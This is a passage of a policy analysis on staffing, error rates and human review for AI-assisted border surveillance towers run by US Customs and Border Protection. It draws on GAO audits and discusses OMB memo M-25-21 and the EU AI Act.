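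The watchers had noticed what was happening and reported it, so better image recognition or a more alert operator would not have changed much. The people who received their warnings already had an explanation for them. The South Korean officers made a similar assumption about the man in the border zone, though the consequences there were far less serious. During the attack, Hamas also disabled cameras along the fence, which left the remote watchers without a view.

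### Nobody has measured it at the towers discussed here

None of the audits or studies of American border towers described so far measured alert fatigue among operators. The inspector general's 2005 review came closest, but it did not measure whether dispatchers became slower to pass on alerts after a run of false ones. The claim that tower operators suffer from alert fatigue therefore rests on laboratory experiments, experience with other alarms and cases like the one at Goseong. It is probably true of stations with many false alerts, but this evidence does not show how large the effect is.

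If its towers record when an operator opens each alert, CBP could fairly easily find out whether false alerts make operators slower or less careful. It could compare how long operators take to open an alert after ten false ones in a row with how long they take after a correct one, at the same station and on equally busy nights. A rise from 15 seconds to two minutes would be a clear warning. So would a growing share of alerts that operators close within a second, because nobody can judge a doubtful thermal image that fast.

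### Ranking alerts and showing confidence

The simplest change to the display would be to put the highest-scoring alerts first. Suppose the example tower's 24 daily alerts include five with high scores, three of them correct, and 19 with low scores, about one of them correct. Precision is then 60% in the first group and about 5% in the second. An operator would have good reason to answer the high-scoring alerts immediately and go through the rest when she has time. Raising the threshold instead would delete the low-scoring alerts, including any correct ones.

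Ranking can also lead operators to miss people, because a detector gives low scores to those who are far away, partly hidden or about as warm as the ground. These include the people trying hardest not to be seen and people lying exhausted under bushes. If operators learn that the lowest-ranked alerts are nearly always animals, they may stop opening them, which would have the same effect as raising the tower's alert threshold above the one its engineers chose. The station could prevent this by regularly checking a random sample of low-ranked alerts.

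Showing the detector's confidence beside each alert would help only if operators could read the score as the chance that the object is a person. If half the images used to train a detector showed people, a score of 80% implies odds of four to one that the object is a person. At a site where only one object in 500 is a person crossing and the rest are animals and brush, the same evidence implies a chance of under 1%. An operator who sees "80%" beside a long series of deer will soon ignore the number. The agency would have to recalculate scores from each station's own results, and again whenever traffic changed. Three plain categories with a known record, such as "six in ten of these were people last month", would be easier to use than a percentage.

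### Inserted test targets

Another idea, from airport screening and medical research, is to make targets less rare by adding artificial ones. A tower's system would occasionally put a recorded image of a real crossing into the alert queue and reveal that it was a test as soon as the operator answered.

The evidence that adding extra targets reduces misses is mixed. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce misses of rare targets, including making people answer more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that worked was mixing bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, into the normal task. This also increased false alarms, according to the study of individual differences. The study of probe trials proposes inserting targets as a remedy, but *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that this gave no better sensitivity than having two people screen each case.

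With a tower, extra false alarms from the operator would mean more wasted trips, but test images would take little time. The example tower sends about 20 false alarms and four correct alerts a day, so adding 16 test images would raise the share of pictures that show a person crossing to about half. At 20 seconds each, they would take the operator a little over five minutes a day. If she handled alerts from many such towers, the time would add up, and the station might have to use fewer test images.

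The tests would also measure how well operators review images, which may be the better reason to use them. If an operator correctly accepted 95% of the test images in March and 80% in August, the station would know that she had become worse at recognising people, without waiting for a death or a press report.

The main danger is that operators may mistake a real alert for a test. The soldier at Goseong ignored a real alarm because he believed it was an error, and regular artificial alerts give every operator a similar excuse to ignore a real one. Operators should therefore have to handle each test exactly like a real alert, up to the point of calling an agent. Old images used in tests would also have to match the tower's terrain, season and time of day, or operators would learn to recognise them.

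### Breaks and feedback

Mackworth found that a half-hour break or an interruption such as a telephone call could restore performance. In a later experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, a 30-second interruption every five minutes, about a tenth of the watch, greatly reduced the decline. An alert could usually wait 30 seconds, but someone would need to cover the station during longer breaks.

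Interruptions help only when they come between signals. A telephone call made Mackworth's observers more alert, but one at Goseong made a soldier miss an alarm. An operator who is constantly answering the radio doesn't need more interruptions, and would probably benefit more from a period with no other duties and an alert that keeps sounding until someone responds.

Feedback has some of the best laboratory support. Telling Mackworth's observers how they were doing reduced or eliminated the decline in their performance. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that even inaccurate feedback can help people find rare targets. A border agency could hardly mislead its staff this way for long, and they would trust it less once they found out. Agents in the field could provide accurate feedback by reporting whether they found a person, an animal, fresh tracks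 or nothing.

The agents' report should go back to the operator who made the decision, and a report that they found nothing must not automatically count as a false alarm. Agents can't tell her whether an alert she dismissed showed a real person, because nobody went to look. The station could have a colleague review a small random sample of dismissed alerts each week, without seeing her decisions, and then show her where they disagreed.

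## How many people the towers need

The weekly review of dismissed alerts takes staff time, as does every other check on a tower. Whether the towers save labour therefore depends partly on how much checking the agency wants to do.

### Four kinds of human review

| Kind of review | What it can catch | Does CBP do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Checking an alert before sending agents | False alarms and nuisance alerts | Yes, though nobody outside CBP knows how thoroughly |
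| Checking on the ground | Alerts that looked right on the screen but weren't | Yes, when agents are free to go |
| Sampling footage for misses | People for whom the tower gave no alert | No public sign of it |
| Auditing the whole system | Faults in sites, equipment, software or staffing | Partly |

EFF's *California Coastal Community Must Reject CBP's AI-Powered Surveillance Tower* (2026) quotes a privacy document in which CBP wrote that the tower sends operators the location and images of each item "for adjudication and response". This is the best evidence that an operator is supposed to check each item before anyone is dispatched.

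Agents using older equipment also checked alerts on a screen to decide whether to go out and where. Context describes a day in September 2022 when a group on a mountain ridge in Arizona tripped a motion sensor, and agents turned a camera towards them from about eight miles (13 km) away. The figures were slightly blurry, but the agents knew the likely route and planned to meet the group at the bottom.

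Some towers may store pictures only of things they detected. Reviewers would then have no footage of missed people to sample, and CBP would have to record continuously at a few towers to look for misses.

CBP audits parts of the system, for example through its autonomy test, and GAO examines the programme from outside. But CBP doesn't routinely check whether surveillance failed when someone dies near a tower, and agents say recording when technology led to an arrest is still a low priority, according to Newsroom America.

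The makers' promise of fewer watchers applies to continuous watching, and all four of these reviews still need people. Government Technology's *Authorities Deploy AI Surveillance Towers Near San Diego* is referring to continuous watching when it describes GDIT's towers as working with "minimal human oversight". But people who watched the feeds sometimes noticed someone the sensors had missed, so they were also doing an informal and unreliable version of the search for misses. An agency that removes them without putting anything in their place saves money partly by giving up that search.

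### The specialists on the northern border

The best public staffing figures come from GAO's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection* (2026), an audit of the Canadian border. At the end of September 2024, the Border Patrol had filled 88 of its 115 posts there (77%) for civilian specialists who monitor cameras and sensors. The share filled ranged from 57% in the Swanton sector, which covers Vermont and nearby parts of New York and New Hampshire, to 92% in the Spokane sector.

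The shortage was worst in Swanton, which had the most to watch. It made 79% of all northern border arrests that year, while Spokane made fewer than 1%. In five years Swanton had also gone from 21 camera towers to 30, and from 804 ground sensors to 1,393.

Across the whole northern border, the number of camera towers rose from 89 to 117 and the number of ground sensors from 3,542 to 4,992, but the number of people watching them didn't rise. In 2018, when the job had a different title, the Border Patrol had 105 posts, 17 of them vacant, which also comes to 88 people. Officials in three sectors told GAO that staff shortages in their communications centres reduced their ability to monitor the equipment.

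A post staffed round the clock takes 168 hours a week. With leave and training, one employee covers perhaps 34 of them, so each post needs about five people. The 88 specialists, some of whom are supervisors, can therefore keep about 18 people on duty at any moment, or just over two per sector. Each person would have six or seven camera towers and about 280 sensors to look after, as well as the radio and the intelligence reports. Filling every vacancy would put only about five more people on duty at any moment, along a border of almost 4,000 miles.

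The vacancies will probably last. Specialists start at GS-5 or GS-7, near the lower end of the federal pay scale, and can rise to GS-9. Officials said many leave for better pay elsewhere, and the senior official in charge of workforce planning told GAO that the Border Patrol had no plans to improve recruitment or retention. GAO recommended that CBP develop a plan. DHS agreed, and said the Border Patrol was offering training to help its processing coordinators, who handle paperwork and transport for people in custody, move into the specialist posts. But the northern sectors had only 16 of their 30 authorised coordinators, so even if all 16 moved, 11 of the 27 vacancies would remain.

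Only three of the 117 towers were autonomous, so these figures shouldn't be used as evidence against autonomous towers. If anything, they support the makers, because software that can watch for people would be most useful where there aren't enough staff to do it. The figures are evidence against the broader idea that surveillance equipment saves staff. GAO concluded that the additional equipment had "amplified the need" for specialists.

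Government Technology describes a similar arrangement for the older towers on the Mexican border, where a single agent sits in front of nearly a dozen monitors and is responsible for hundreds of miles of desert.

### The work in 16,000 false alarms

The table shows how much work would remain for people if software did all the watching. It uses the hypothetical network from the section on false alarms, which has 800 towers with 20 false alarms a day at each, or 16,000 in total. It compares the work of checking these alarms with other jobs the network might create. A post means one person on duty at all times.

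| Task | Hours a day | Posts | People employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching 800 feeds, 12 to a person | 1,600 | 67 | 330 |
| Watching 800 feeds, 36 to a person | 533 | 22 | 110 |
| Checking 16,000 false alarms at 30 seconds each | 133 | 5 to 6 | 28 |
| Checking 16,000 false alarms at 3 minutes each | 800 | 33 | 170 |
| Checking 160,000 nuisance alerts at 30 seconds each | 1,333 | 56 | 280 |
| Sending one agent for two hours to each false alarm | 32,000 | 1,333 | 6,700 |

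The last row shows why checking alerts before dispatch is so valuable. A two-hour trip takes 240 times as long as a 30-second check, so checking saves time overall if it prevents more than one trip in 240. Without it, the network would need 6,700 agents just to respond to alerts caused by deer and bushes, more than three times as many as the Border Patrol has on the entire northern border.

A quicker review can take more staff time overall. If operators spend 30 seconds on each false alarm and still send someone to 10% of them, the trips take 3,200 hours a day and the total is 3,333. If they spend three minutes and send someone to only 1%, the total falls to 1,120 hours. Giving every alarm 30 seconds and only the doubtful tenth a further three minutes would take 213 hours of review and, if it also cuts wasted trips to 1%, 533 hours in all. These savings assume that operators who send someone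 to fewer false alarms don't also dismiss more real people, which they probably would.

Nuisance alerts could matter more than any of this. If each tower detected a total of 200 residents, ranch vehicles, hikers and agents a day, there would be 160,000 such alerts a day. Operators can't resolve most of them by studying the image more closely. An operator may see at once that an image shows a man with a dog but still not know whether he lives there.

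### Averages and nights

The table's figure of five or six posts is right only if alerts arrive evenly and any free operator can take any alert, and neither is true at present. The northern border alone has eight sectors with their own communications centres, so keeping one person on duty in each would already take more than six posts. CBP wants to bring all the towers into one centralized system, according to FedScoop. If operators at a quiet centre could then take alerts from a busy one, the number of posts needed might come closer to the table's figure.

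The uneven arrival of alerts is harder to fix, because many people who want to avoid notice cross at night, when deer and coyotes are also active. A station with ten of the example towers gets about 240 alerts a day, or an average of ten an hour. If its one operator spends an average of three minutes on each, she is busy half the time on average, but more than that when alerts cluster at night.

If alerts arrive at random and some take much longer than others, a standard formula gives the average wait before she opens one:

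$$\text{wait} = t\,\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

Here $t$ is the average time per alert and $\rho$ is the share of time she is busy. At ten alerts an hour, the wait is three minutes. If 16 an hour arrive during the eight hours of darkness and seven an hour during the rest of the day, the daily total is the same, but at night she is busy 80% of the time and the wait rises to about 12 minutes. Someone walking at 3 mph (5 km/h) covers 0.6 miles (1 km) in that time, which is 40% of the standard tower's stated range for people.

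Above 20 alerts an hour, she can't keep up. On a windy night with 25 an hour, about 30 alerts would be waiting after six hours, and a new one would wait an hour and a half. Averaged over the month, she might still be busy about half the time. Checking each of the 25 alerts for 30 seconds would take her less than 13 minutes an hour, which is another reason to check every alert briefly before examining any of them at length.

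Borrowing operators from a neighbouring station helps less than it seems, because wind that triggers false alerts at one station is probably triggering them at the other too.

### Who is free to go

A correct alert is of little use if no one can act on it. According to GAO, the northern sectors had 1,948 Border Patrol agents at the end of September 2024, 6% fewer than five years earlier and 78% of the authorised number. Thirty-five of the 49 stations reported having too few agents for their duties.

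With five agents employed for each one on duty, a station has about eight on duty at a time to cover an average of 82 miles of border. In an eight-hour shift, those eight agents could make 32 two-hour trips if they went alone and did nothing else. Four example towers produce about 32 alerts in that time, so responding to every alert would occupy all eight agents for the whole shift.

Agents also have many other duties, some of them created by successful alerts. Maine has no immigration detention facility, so after an arrest there two agents may have to drive the person to Vermont or New Hampshire and back. Officials in Swanton said that processing migrants had left them less able to go after drug shipments. A tower that finds more people adds to this work, so even if the agency wants more detections, it can't count them as labour saved.

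The 2005 review of ground sensors and the agents interviewed about deaths near the towers both described alerts that nobody was free to answer, but neither gave a number for autonomous towers. An unanswered alert also doesn't prove that the station was short of agents, since agents sometimes wait on purpose.

How quickly agents must arrive depends on the place. The group on the Arizona ridge had a long descent ahead, so agents could plan to be waiting for them. Good roads run close to much of the Canadian border, and officials told GAO that people who cross there can quickly blend into nearby communities. A 45-minute drive could be fast enough to get ahead of the Arizona group but too slow to catch people crossing from Canada.

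### The cost of looking for misses

Sampling footage for missed detections adds to the work of checking alerts. The 800 towers would produce 19,200 hours of footage a day if each had one camera recording all the time. Watching a random 1% of it at normal speed would take 192 hours a day, or eight posts staffed round the clock. This is more time than the quick check of all 16,000 false alarms would take.

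Reviewing all of a tower's footage would find few missed crossings. If four people cross in front of a tower each day and it misses 5% of them, a reviewer would have to watch about 120 hours of footage to find each person missed. If only four people cross every ten days, that rises to about 1,200 hours. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the camera was pointing the right way and that the reviewer was still paying attention after watching hours of empty desert.

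CBP could learn far more from the same hours of review by choosing which footage to watch. On the northern border, about 60% of the ground sensors take photographs or video. If one photographs a person inside a tower's viewshed and the tower gave no alert, the tower probably missed that person, and staff need to check only a few minutes of its footage. Fresh footprints or an arrest further inland could prompt the same check. These cases would show what sort of people the detector misses, but CBP would still need a small random sample or role players to estimate the miss rate.

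### Where the saved work might go

The makers' claim looks good if each watcher would otherwise monitor a dozen feeds and false alarms can be checked quickly, since posts would then fall from 67 to about six. If each alert took three minutes to check, they would fall only to 33. If the towers also produced 160,000 nuisance alerts, even quick checks would require about 61 posts in total, almost as many as watching the feeds.

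The saving also depends on how closely the agency was watching its cameras before, because an agency that barely watched them has little labour to save. Uno TV reports that each agent has dozens of cameras at some older towers. At 36 feeds per agent, the whole network needs only 22 watchers at a time, and careful review of the false alarms would take more people than that. The computer-vision towers might still be much better than the watchers at finding people.

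Wasted trips can cancel the saving altogether. A station with 12 example towers used to need one watcher round the clock, or 24 hours of work a day. It now gets about 290 alerts, which take 4.8 hours to check at a minute each. If operators send an agent to 5% of the 240 false alarms, those 12 trips take another 24 hours, and the station is worse off than before. If they send someone to 2%, the trips take about 10 hours and the station saves roughly nine hours a day. So a difference of three percentage points in how well operators recognise a false alarm decides whether the station saves any labour at all. (The old watcher presumably sent agents on some wasted trips too, and these would have to be subtracted.)

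Some of the work, such as maintenance, is done by people who aren't on the Border Patrol's rosters. In the Detroit sector, the availability of cameras on the newer northern towers fell from about 90% of the time in fiscal 2021 to 76% in fiscal 2024. In Swanton it fell from 98% to 86%. Officials told GAO that the old cameras had reached the end of their lives and that problems with the manufacturer had delayed the new ones. When about a third of the cameras on the southern border were out of order in 2024, GDIT said it had no contract to monitor and maintain those towers, according to Government Technology.

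If each of the 2,300 planned towers needed only two one-day maintenance visits a year from a pair of technicians, the work would take 9,200 working days, or about 42 full-time technicians, not counting driving time. Suppliers also need people to prepare the images used to train the software. CBP's privacy document provides for keeping this training data indefinitely, and presumably somebody has to label at least part of it.

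This arithmetic doesn't support the larger hope, described in *A 10 Million Scarecrow* (2021), that a line of towers would reduce the number of agents needed to patrol the 2,000-mile southern border. Software can replace hours spent watching a screen, but agents still have to drive to a ridge or give someone water. CBP's commissioner made a more defensible claim when he told Congress, as Reason reports, that the smart wall "maximizes the use" of agents.

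### Records that would settle it

On present evidence, the towers probably do reduce the hours people spend watching screens. It is much less certain that they reduce the total hours a station works, and no figures that would decide it have turned up in GAO's audits or in CBP's announcements. A station could collect most of them from records it may already keep:

- the number of alerts in each hour of each shift, sorted into crossings, other people and vehicles, animals, and unknown
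- the time each alert waited before an operator opened it, and the time she then spent on it
- the time from her decision to the agents' arrival, the agent-hours the trip took, and what they found
- the reason for every alert that got no response, with separate codes for "no agent free", "too far away" and "waiting on purpose"
- hours spent on repairs, including the contractor's

Along with the average time alerts wait to be opened, CBP should publish the wait that the slowest 5% exceeded, with a separate figure for nights. The average alone wouldn't be enough, because an average of three minutes could mean that every alert waited three minutes, or that nine in ten were opened at once and the tenth waited half an hour.

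Arrests along the Mexican border have fallen so far since 2024 that almost any station there would show fewer hours now, with or without new towers, so comparing a station's hours before and after its towers arrived would no longer be enough. CBP still has most of its planned towers to install, so it could compare stations that receive them this year with similar stations that are due to receive them later. If total hours fell further at the stations with new towers, and those stations found at least as large a share of the people crossing, the towers would have saved labour. If only the hours at the screen fell, the work would have moved to the agents in the trucks.

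## How much human review the rules require

The US law behind CBP's tower expansion requires the agency to test its towers, but it doesn't require anyone to check their alerts. Federal rules on AI would require more if Homeland Security classed the towers as "high-impact", but in 2024 the department decided that software matching their description didn't need the equivalent label. The European Union has stricter rules but has postponed them until December 2027.

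### What Congress means by "autonomous"

The *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 90004* (2025) gave CBP $6.168 billion in July 2025 for border technology, including surveillance towers. CBP can't spend any of this money on towers along the southwest or northern border unless it has "tested and accepted" them as autonomous.

Under the law, a system is autonomous if it uses AI or similar software and is designed to "accurately detect, identify, classify, and track items of interest in real time". It must also be able to make operational adjustments "without the active engagement of personnel or continuous human command or control". Congress didn't define operational adjustments, but turning a camera towards something the radar has picked up is an obvious example. Because the definition concerns how the tower runs, a tower can meet it whether agents check every alert or none.

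The law doesn't set a numerical error limit either. Its only wording on the subject is "accurately". CBP designs the test, decides which towers pass and then uses them, and the law doesn't require CBP to publish the results.

There is a reasonable case for keeping numerical limits out of the law. A tower's precision depends on how many people cross in front of it, and its sensitivity depends on the terrain, so a single limit could be too lax in one valley and impossible to meet in the next. But Congress could still have required CBP to measure and report misses and false alarms.

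The condition is also narrower than press accounts suggest. It covers only money from this fund, whereas Fortune (2026) writes that the law requires CBP to buy only autonomous towers. It also names only the southwest and northern borders, although the same section pays for technology on "maritime borders" too. This omission could matter a great deal, because CBP's 1,497 planned new towers are models for coasts and other waters. A tower on the Great Lakes would presumably count as being on the northern border, but one overlooking the Pacific at San Clemente probably wouldn't. CBP wants autonomous functions on all its towers and may well test the coastal ones anyway, but the wording doesn't seem to require it to.

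Congress did not add an error limit or a review duty when it passed the *Secure America Act* (2026) in June 2026. The act gave CBP another $3.45 billion for border technology and repeated both the condition and the definition word for word. Early criticism of the definition was about competition. The Intercept's *Trump's Big Beautiful Gift to Anduril* (2025) argued that it essentially gave Anduril a monopoly, since only that company's towers qualified at the time. Other suppliers have since qualified under the autonomy test, which addresses the complaint about competition, but the concern about errors remains.

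### The rules for high-impact AI

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for federal agencies, issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025 with extra requirements for "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact when the AI's output is "a principal basis for decisions or actions" that significantly affect people's rights or safety, as quoted in Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026).

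An agency must test a high-impact system before deployment, assess its impact and then monitor it for harm. It must also train the staff who use it, build in a suitable fail-safe, offer a way to appeal and collect feedback from users. This list comes from FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). The memorandum also calls for human oversight suited to the use, but it sets no maximum error rate and doesn't require a person to check every output.

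These duties would fit the towers' known problems fairly well. Monitoring for harm could include examining deaths near towers. The fail-safe could warn the operator when the radar stops working, and agents could use the feedback channel to report groups they found from footprints after a tower gave no alert. It is harder to say what an appeal would involve, since most people who set off an alert never learn that they did.

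Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet the requirements or "safely discontinue" the system. If CBP had classed the detectors as high-impact, it would have had to meet the requirements for hundreds of towers or switch the detectors off, so it had a strong reason to avoid the label.

Homeland Security publishes an inventory of its AI uses and classifies each one. The version posted in January 2026 listed 51 active uses as high-impact and 108 as not high-impact. Another 46 fell into categories that OMB presumes to be high-impact, but the department had decided that these uses weren't, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). Many of the 46 were at CBP or Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), and the department's usual reason was that the AI only supported a decision. FedScoop doesn't mention the towers in its coverage of that version or the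 July update, so the best public evidence of how the department classifies them is the 2024 inventory.

That inventory used an earlier OMB memorandum, which had a similar test for AI that affects rights. It included a CBP system that detects and distinguishes people, animals and vehicles at the border. The department decided that the system did not affect rights because an agent reviews its output before making a decision, according to Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow*. The description matches the tower software, though Just Security doesn't name the towers.

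CBP may have more trouble making this argument under the newer memorandum, M-25-21, which allows a use to be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. CBP could still argue that an alert is only one of several things an agent considers. But on an empty stretch of desert at night, an alert may be the only reason anyone looks at a particular hillside, and the decision to send agents there seems to rest on little else.

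The department has treated at least one similar detector differently. The Coast Guard, which is part of Homeland Security, had a camera tool for finding people in distress in the water, and the inventory listed it as high-impact until the Coast Guard retired it in 2026. A coastal tower that detects people in small boats does a similar job, though its main purpose is enforcement. Officials also promote the towers as a way to find people in distress, and if that is one of their purposes, a missed detection can affect someone's safety as much as a miss by the Coast Guard's tool.

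The public wouldn't necessarily learn much from a high-impact label. In the 2024 inventory, CBP gave the same explanation of risks for every such system that had not received extra time to comply. It said it had identified and reduced the risks and that the details might be too sensitive to publish. In the July 2026 update, CBP downgraded a tool for checking travellers' identities without explaining why, and removed the risk information it had previously published.

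CBP also has its own directive, which requires an impact assessment for AI that affects civil rights, safety or access to services (U.S. Customs and Border Protection, 2025). Here too, the requirement covers only systems that count as having such effects, so whether a surveillance tower needs an assessment depends largely on what the agency thinks an alert does.

### Privacy policies for the towers

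Federal law requires an agency to publish a privacy impact assessment before it buys or develops technology that collects identifiable information about people. Homeland Security first prepares a shorter document, a privacy threshold analysis, to decide whether a full assessment is necessary. CBP has done full assessments for its surveillance technologies. In one from 2014, quoted in Reader Supported News' *Border Patrol Wants Advanced AI to Spy on American Cities*, CBP warned that towers might record people or activities "beyond the scope of CBP's authorities".

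An assessment tells the public what an agency intends to do. In GAO's *Law Enforcement* (2024), auditors looked at the internal policies that tell staff what to do, and checked them for six protections:

- which information staff may collect
- what they may use it for
- when they may share it
- how they must secure it
- how long they may keep it
- who checks that they follow the rules

CBP's policy for body-worn cameras covered all six protections but, by EFF's reading of GAO's chart, its policies for towers, surveillance balloons and ground sensors covered none. GAO's standard was low, since it gave credit if a policy discussed a protection "to any degree" or pointed to a more general policy that did.

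GAO's audit covered documents, so it doesn't show that anyone misused tower footage. The six protections don't concern detection, and a tower could satisfy all of them and still miss many of the people who walk past. The last protection is relevant to human review because it calls for audits or checks by supervisors, and GAO found no mention of either in the tower policies. Such checks would cover how staff handle personal information, but a supervisor reviewing the records could also see which alerts nobody had opened.

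CBP responded that its public assessments already covered privacy and that staff could read them. GAO replied that these assessments often leave out details that might help smugglers, may not name particular systems, and sometimes cover several technologies. An operator deciding whether she may save a clip of a rancher's yard needs more specific instructions. CBP agreed to fix its policies and expected to finish by November 2025. GAO still lists the recommendation as open because it has not yet confirmed what CBP has done.

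GAO had also recommended that Homeland Security's Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties assess surveillance technologies for bias. The department agreed, but in June 2025 it asked GAO to close those recommendations because it had sent layoff notices to the office's employees. GAO refused, noting that the law still provides for an officer to run the office. Even before the layoffs, the office's officials had told GAO that they didn't know all the surveillance technologies the department's agencies were using.

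The Constitution adds few review requirements. GAO notes that the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, generally doesn't protect what people do in public view, so CBP doesn't need a warrant to watch a hillside. In a 2001 case about a thermal imager, however, the Supreme Court held that the government carries out a search when it uses a device not in general public use to learn details of a home that it could otherwise have learned only by going inside. A tower's thermal camera might raise the same question if an operator pointed it at a house.

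Some towers are close enough to communities for this to matter. In Mission, Texas, CBP put an Anduril tower outside an RV park, where it couldn't see the border without also recording the community, according to EFF. Two churches were within its view. Dave Maass of EFF told Reason that the towers watch border residents more than migrants or cartels. This is probably true near towns, though the balance must be different in remote desert.

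Local governments can sometimes impose limits as landlords, because many towers stand on city or county land. San Clemente tried to write such a limit into its lease, but CBP refused. In 2024 EFF and a local group opposed renewing the lease for a tower beside a public park and narrowly lost. A lease could in principle require CBP to report its error rates, but a city has little bargaining power if CBP can rent other land nearby.

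### Keeping footage to train detectors

CBP's privacy threshold analysis indicates that the agency may keep tower images for 30 days and that data used to train the software "should not be deleted". EFF calls this a contradiction and objects that the public is paying for its own images to become "fuel for Anduril's product".

The two passages may be consistent, since CBP could delete most images after 30 days and keep a selection for training. But in the passages that EFF quotes, CBP doesn't explain how it chooses the selection, whether it removes images of homes, or who else may use the images. In 2020 CBP said it would work with the National Archives, which oversees how long agencies keep their records, on a schedule for deleting training data. EFF later asked the Archives for records of those discussions, and the Archives replied that it had none. CBP hasn't produced any either.

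CBP has good practical reasons to keep some images. Detectors do badly on terrain that was not in their training data, and images from a tower's own site are the best way to adapt the software to it. Engineers also need a fixed set of old images to check whether a new version misses people the previous version detected.

The present arrangement could still harm people by keeping some images too long and deleting other footage too soon. A picture of a resident walking her dog may stay in the training data indefinitely, while video that could show whether a tower missed a dying man is deleted after 30 days. Privacy advocates want CBP to delete footage sooner, and people investigating deaths want it to keep more. CBP could partly satisfy both by keeping video from towers near human remains and a small random sample of other footage for testing, with homes in the sample blurred and access to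 it restricted. It could then set a deletion date for everything else.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, most of which it lists in Annex III. The section on migration and border control includes AI that public authorities use for "detecting, recognising or identifying natural persons", except when checking travel documents. Because the verbs are joined by "or", software that detects a person without identifying them appears to be covered. It is less clear whether the list covers a tower that recognises only boats or vehicles, but an authority that uses one to find the people on board would probably struggle to argue that it doesn't.

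Article 14 requires the supplier to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for faults and unexpected behaviour, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias as something they should stay aware of. This is unusual in a law, but the psychological evidence suggests that awareness alone does little to prevent the bias.

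Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every alert. It requires two people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. A tower that only reports "person" doesn't identify anyone, so the rule doesn't apply to it. Even for systems the rule covers, EU or national lawmakers can waive it in border control if they consider it disproportionate.

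Other articles would do more to expose errors. Suppliers must tell buyers how accurate the system is and which accuracy metrics they used, then collect data on how it performs in service. Agencies must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. They must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. At 24 alerts a day, one tower would produce about 4,400 alerts in that time. If the logs also recorded what operators did, an auditor could count the alerts nobody had opened. The logs couldn't reveal people the tower never detected. The Act also sets no maximum error rate.

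Several exemptions could remove a tower from these rules:

- The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A police camera that looks for migrants would be covered, but one run by an army on a tense border might not be.
- A system on the Annex III list can escape the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only does a preparatory task for a later assessment.
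- An authority can operate a system that was already in use when the duties begin until August 2030 before complying, unless its design changes significantly.

A supplier could claim the exemption for preparatory tasks by arguing that the tower merely prepares a decision for an officer, which resembles Homeland Security's argument about its own detector. The claim looks weaker in Europe, because Annex III lists detecting people as a high-risk use in its own right. The exemption is also unavailable if a system profiles people, meaning that it uses their personal data to assess things like their behaviour. Ranking walkers by how suspicious their movements looked might count as profiling.

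Border agencies register their high-risk systems in a part of the EU database that the public can't see, so outsiders may not be able to check which exemptions suppliers and agencies have claimed.

The duties for systems on the Annex III list were due to begin in August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date and the allowance for existing systems give agencies a reason to install towers before the deadline. A tower put into service in November 2027 could have until August 2030 to comply, while an identical one installed a month later would have to comply at once. The Act does not cover the Anduril towers on the English coast, because the United Kingdom has left the EU.

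### Whether an agent's decision is enough

CBP's position is that people decide what to do about what the software finds. The Department of Homeland Security (2023) described CBP's models to Congress as "enhancing the judgment and decision-making of CBP Officers" and then mentioned the towers as part of the same effort.

A good argument for this view is that a tower doesn't identify people. If it labels a cow as a person, an operator can usually correct the error in a few seconds, and if she doesn't, agents waste a trip. An agent who reaches a real person still has to find out who they are before arresting anyone. A false match from face recognition is more dangerous because it can link an innocent person to a crime by name. On this view, applying the duties for high-impact AI to towers would produce a lot of paperwork about minor errors, such as mislabeled animals.

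Just Security objects that the detector's entire purpose is to lead to agents stopping and detaining people, which plainly affects their rights. It also argues that an output can be "a principal basis" for a decision without being the main reason for it, and points out that people tend to defer to automated output. Fortune reports a broader worry that autonomous towers shift border decisions to AI, despite expert warnings about bias.

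False alerts may also affect people in ways that don't show up in any single decision. GAO cites a report by Chicago's inspector general, which found that some police officers had treated a person's presence in an area with frequent gunshot-detection alerts as part of their justification for a stop. Nothing similar has come to light at the border. But a ranch road that sets off a dozen nuisance alerts a day could also come to be seen as suspicious, even if operators correctly dismissed every one.

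Misses create a more basic problem for CBP's position, because there is no alert for an agent to decide on. Suppose 1,000 people walk past a group of towers. The towers give alerts for 850 of them, and the busy operators open 765 of those alerts. An agent has reviewed every alert that led to action, so CBP could truthfully report that a person made each decision. But nobody made a decision about the 150 people the towers missed or the 85 whose alerts were never opened.

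Individual decisions don't reveal error rates either. An operator can see that a picture shows a coyote, but she is unlikely to notice that the share of correct alerts has fallen from 16% to 10% since a software update in June. Someone has to add up the records to find that out. According to Newsroom America, *MIT Technology Review* reported that Homeland Security doesn't track measures of the towers' success or failure.

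The rules deal with these errors quite differently.

| Rules | False alerts | Misses | Ignored alerts | In force for towers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US budget laws of 2025 and 2026 | Left to CBP's own test | Left to CBP's own test | Not covered | Yes, for towers bought with that money on the southwest and northern borders |
| M-25-21, for high-impact AI | Testing, monitoring and human oversight | Testing and monitoring | Monitoring could include them | Only if Homeland Security classes the towers as high-impact |
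| EU AI Act, for high-risk AI | People must be able to override the system | Accuracy figures for buyers, and monitoring in service | Logs could reveal them | Not until December 2027 at the earliest |

None of these rules clearly requires an agency to look for people its towers missed. Under a lenient reading of M-25-21 or the AI Act, an agency could monitor only what the system reports. Of the four kinds of human review described in the previous section, agencies are therefore most likely to skip the search for misses, because it takes a lot of staff time and mostly reveals the system's failures.

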